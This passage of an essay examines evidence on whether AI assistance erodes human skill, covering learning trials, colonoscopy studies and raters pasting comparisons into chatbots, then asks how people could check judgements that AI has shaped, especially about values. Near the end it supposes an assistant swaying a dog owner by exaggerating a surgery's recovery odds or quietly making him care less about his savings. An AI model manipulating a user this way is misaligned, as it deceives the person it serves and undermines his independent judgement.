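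In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates, only some of whom could use AI, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Everyone then immediately took a test without AI. The group that had studied without AI scored 56.3%, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead. Most AI users had worked with it, for instance by asking it to explain concepts. The 9% who mainly had it do the work, only a handful of students, submitted better essays that day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI.

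Other trials fit this pattern fairly well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a study in which Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. It raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and didn't detectably lower exam scores. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers, in which those who had AI while learning didn't finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later performance was more closely related to how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

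Fan concludes that this evidence doesn't support any claim about whole populations, in either direction. The experiments are small, and the large records of everyday AI use don't show what users can do without AI.

Most of these people were still learning, but AI is often checked by experts. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI that spots polyps. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found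 per procedure did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
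| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as they had before it was introduced. For experienced doctors, the trial can't rule out a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The AI didn't noticeably help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

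People who misjudge how well they are doing with an AI may rely on it too much, even if they haven't lost any skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the share of people who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2% over three surveys. It also takes their falling confidence as evidence that they were getting worse at checking AI answers, but they may have lost confidence because they discovered how hard checking is.

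### Ratings that people get from an AI

An AI can also supply feedback that is meant to come from people. A paid rater with 40 pairs of answers to compare could paste each pair into a chatbot and submit its choices, and the developer would record them as human. Unlike a rater whom a model misleads during training, this rater may not read the answers at all.

Suppose raters who judge for themselves choose answer A 40% of the time, and the chatbot chooses it 90% of the time. If 30% of the ratings come from the chatbot, A wins 55% of the comparisons. The reward model then predicts that people prefer A, although most people who compared the answers themselves preferred the other one.

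Fan cites a related finding from an Anthropic report that educators automated the grading in nearly half of their chatbot conversations about assessment. Teachers aren't AI raters, and the figure doesn't give the share of all marking that AI does, because teachers who mark by hand don't appear in a chatbot's records. But it shows that some people hand over judgements that others may assume they made themselves.

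AI-generated ratings are harder to detect than AI-written essays. Contractor and Reyes ran the students' essays through a detector, which flagged 22.2 percentage points more of the text in the AI group, but a rater's click leaves no text to examine. Their other precaution, having staff in the room, would work better for ratings. The group that wasn't allowed AI hardly used it. A developer could have a small sample of raters work without AI under supervision and compare their choices with everyone else's. This wouldn't remove any earlier influence of AI on the raters.

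### Finding a check that AI has not shaped

Comparison groups without AI can show what difference the AI made, as in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. Fan wants to do this on a larger scale by linking people's chatbot records, with their consent, to independent tests. The study would also vary whether the AI gives people answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Such groups may become harder to form, however. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect that as AI extenders become more integrated with people, taking the extenders away for an exam will become harder, and perhaps even unethical.

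Records from before people used AI avoid this problem. For example, Pedersen and colleagues measured each doctor's detection rate before the AI was introduced. A hospital could also keep a set of X-rays that radiologists had read without AI, and ask today's radiologists to read them again. Different readings would show that judgement had shifted, but the cause might be AI, better training or a new textbook. Old records also lack answers to questions that nobody had thought of at the time.

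The man with the limping dog could ask an assistant from another company. If the two assistants give incompatible diagnoses, at least one is wrong. He can conclude less if they agree, because both may have learned from the same web pages. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper on whether to believe AI systems' reports about their inner states, would count similar reports from differently designed and trained systems as evidence that the reports are true. But those systems could all have learned from human writing how people describe their inner states. The suggestion comes from an analysis Claude produced, and the paper acknowledges that this analysis is open to the same doubts as the reports.

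Outcomes in the world are harder for an AI to influence. If the dog has arthritis, two weeks' rest won't cure it, whatever anyone believes. But a single outcome proves little, since a sprain can heal despite bad advice. Many outcomes also take years to appear, and people have to measure them. In the Norwegian trial, the doctors estimated the size of the polyps themselves, so the result depended partly on the judgement under test. The Polish study instead counted adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

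A proof checker is the strictest check, because persuasion has no effect on it. It can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or that the formal statement captures what someone meant. For example, an AI might prove that a painkiller schedule never exceeds a dog's daily limit. If the AI entered the limit in grams when the vet meant milligrams, the checker would still accept the proof.

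### Why values are harder to check than facts

The vet takes an X-ray, diagnoses arthritis and offers to operate. The dog is 13, and the operation would use up most of the man's savings. He asks his assistant what to do.

| Check | Does the dog have arthritis? | Should he pay for the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | vets who don't use AI can examine the dog | shows whether AI users choose differently, not who chooses better |
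| Earlier records | an old X-ray may show when the joint changed | shows what he once thought, which he may have good reason to revise |
| Separately built systems | if they disagree, at least one is wrong | they may disagree because reasonable people do |
| Outcomes | a surgeon can see the joint | he learns how it went, and still has to judge whether it was worth it |
| Machine-checked proof | can't examine a dog | shows what follows from his principles, not which principles to hold |

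Whether a patient has arthritis depends on the condition of the joint, regardless of what anyone thinks. But the checks on the decision to operate all end with someone comparing one judgement with another, and AI may have shaped both.

Moral judgement looks like a basic source in Alston's sense, because any argument that it is reliable seems to need a moral judgement as a premise. If he is right about basic sources, moral judgements can still be justified, just as sight can still be trusted. But people who look out of the same window usually agree on whether there is a goldfinch outside, and Alston mentions such agreement as a familiar, though circular, reason to trust the senses. People disagree about values even without AI, so disagreement about values is weaker evidence that something has gone wrong than disagreement about what people see. It would also be harder to notice if an AI had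 caused the disagreement about values.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines a more extreme case, in which humans who serve ants set up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood things like space travel. The council decides to send some ants through space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this and can't settle it by asking the ants, who have no concept of a spaceship. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer. The story concerns AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and it sets aside the possibility of people merging with AI. The man with the dog is in a much better position than the ants, since he understands what an operation is and can discuss it with friends.

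He can also separate out the factual parts of his decision, such as how much pain the dog is in, how often 13-year-old dogs recover from this operation, and what happens without it. If the assistant swayed him by exaggerating the chance of recovery, he might find the error by checking the vet's records. But he couldn't use those records to check whether he had been right to care about his savings, if the assistant had swayed him by making him care less about them.
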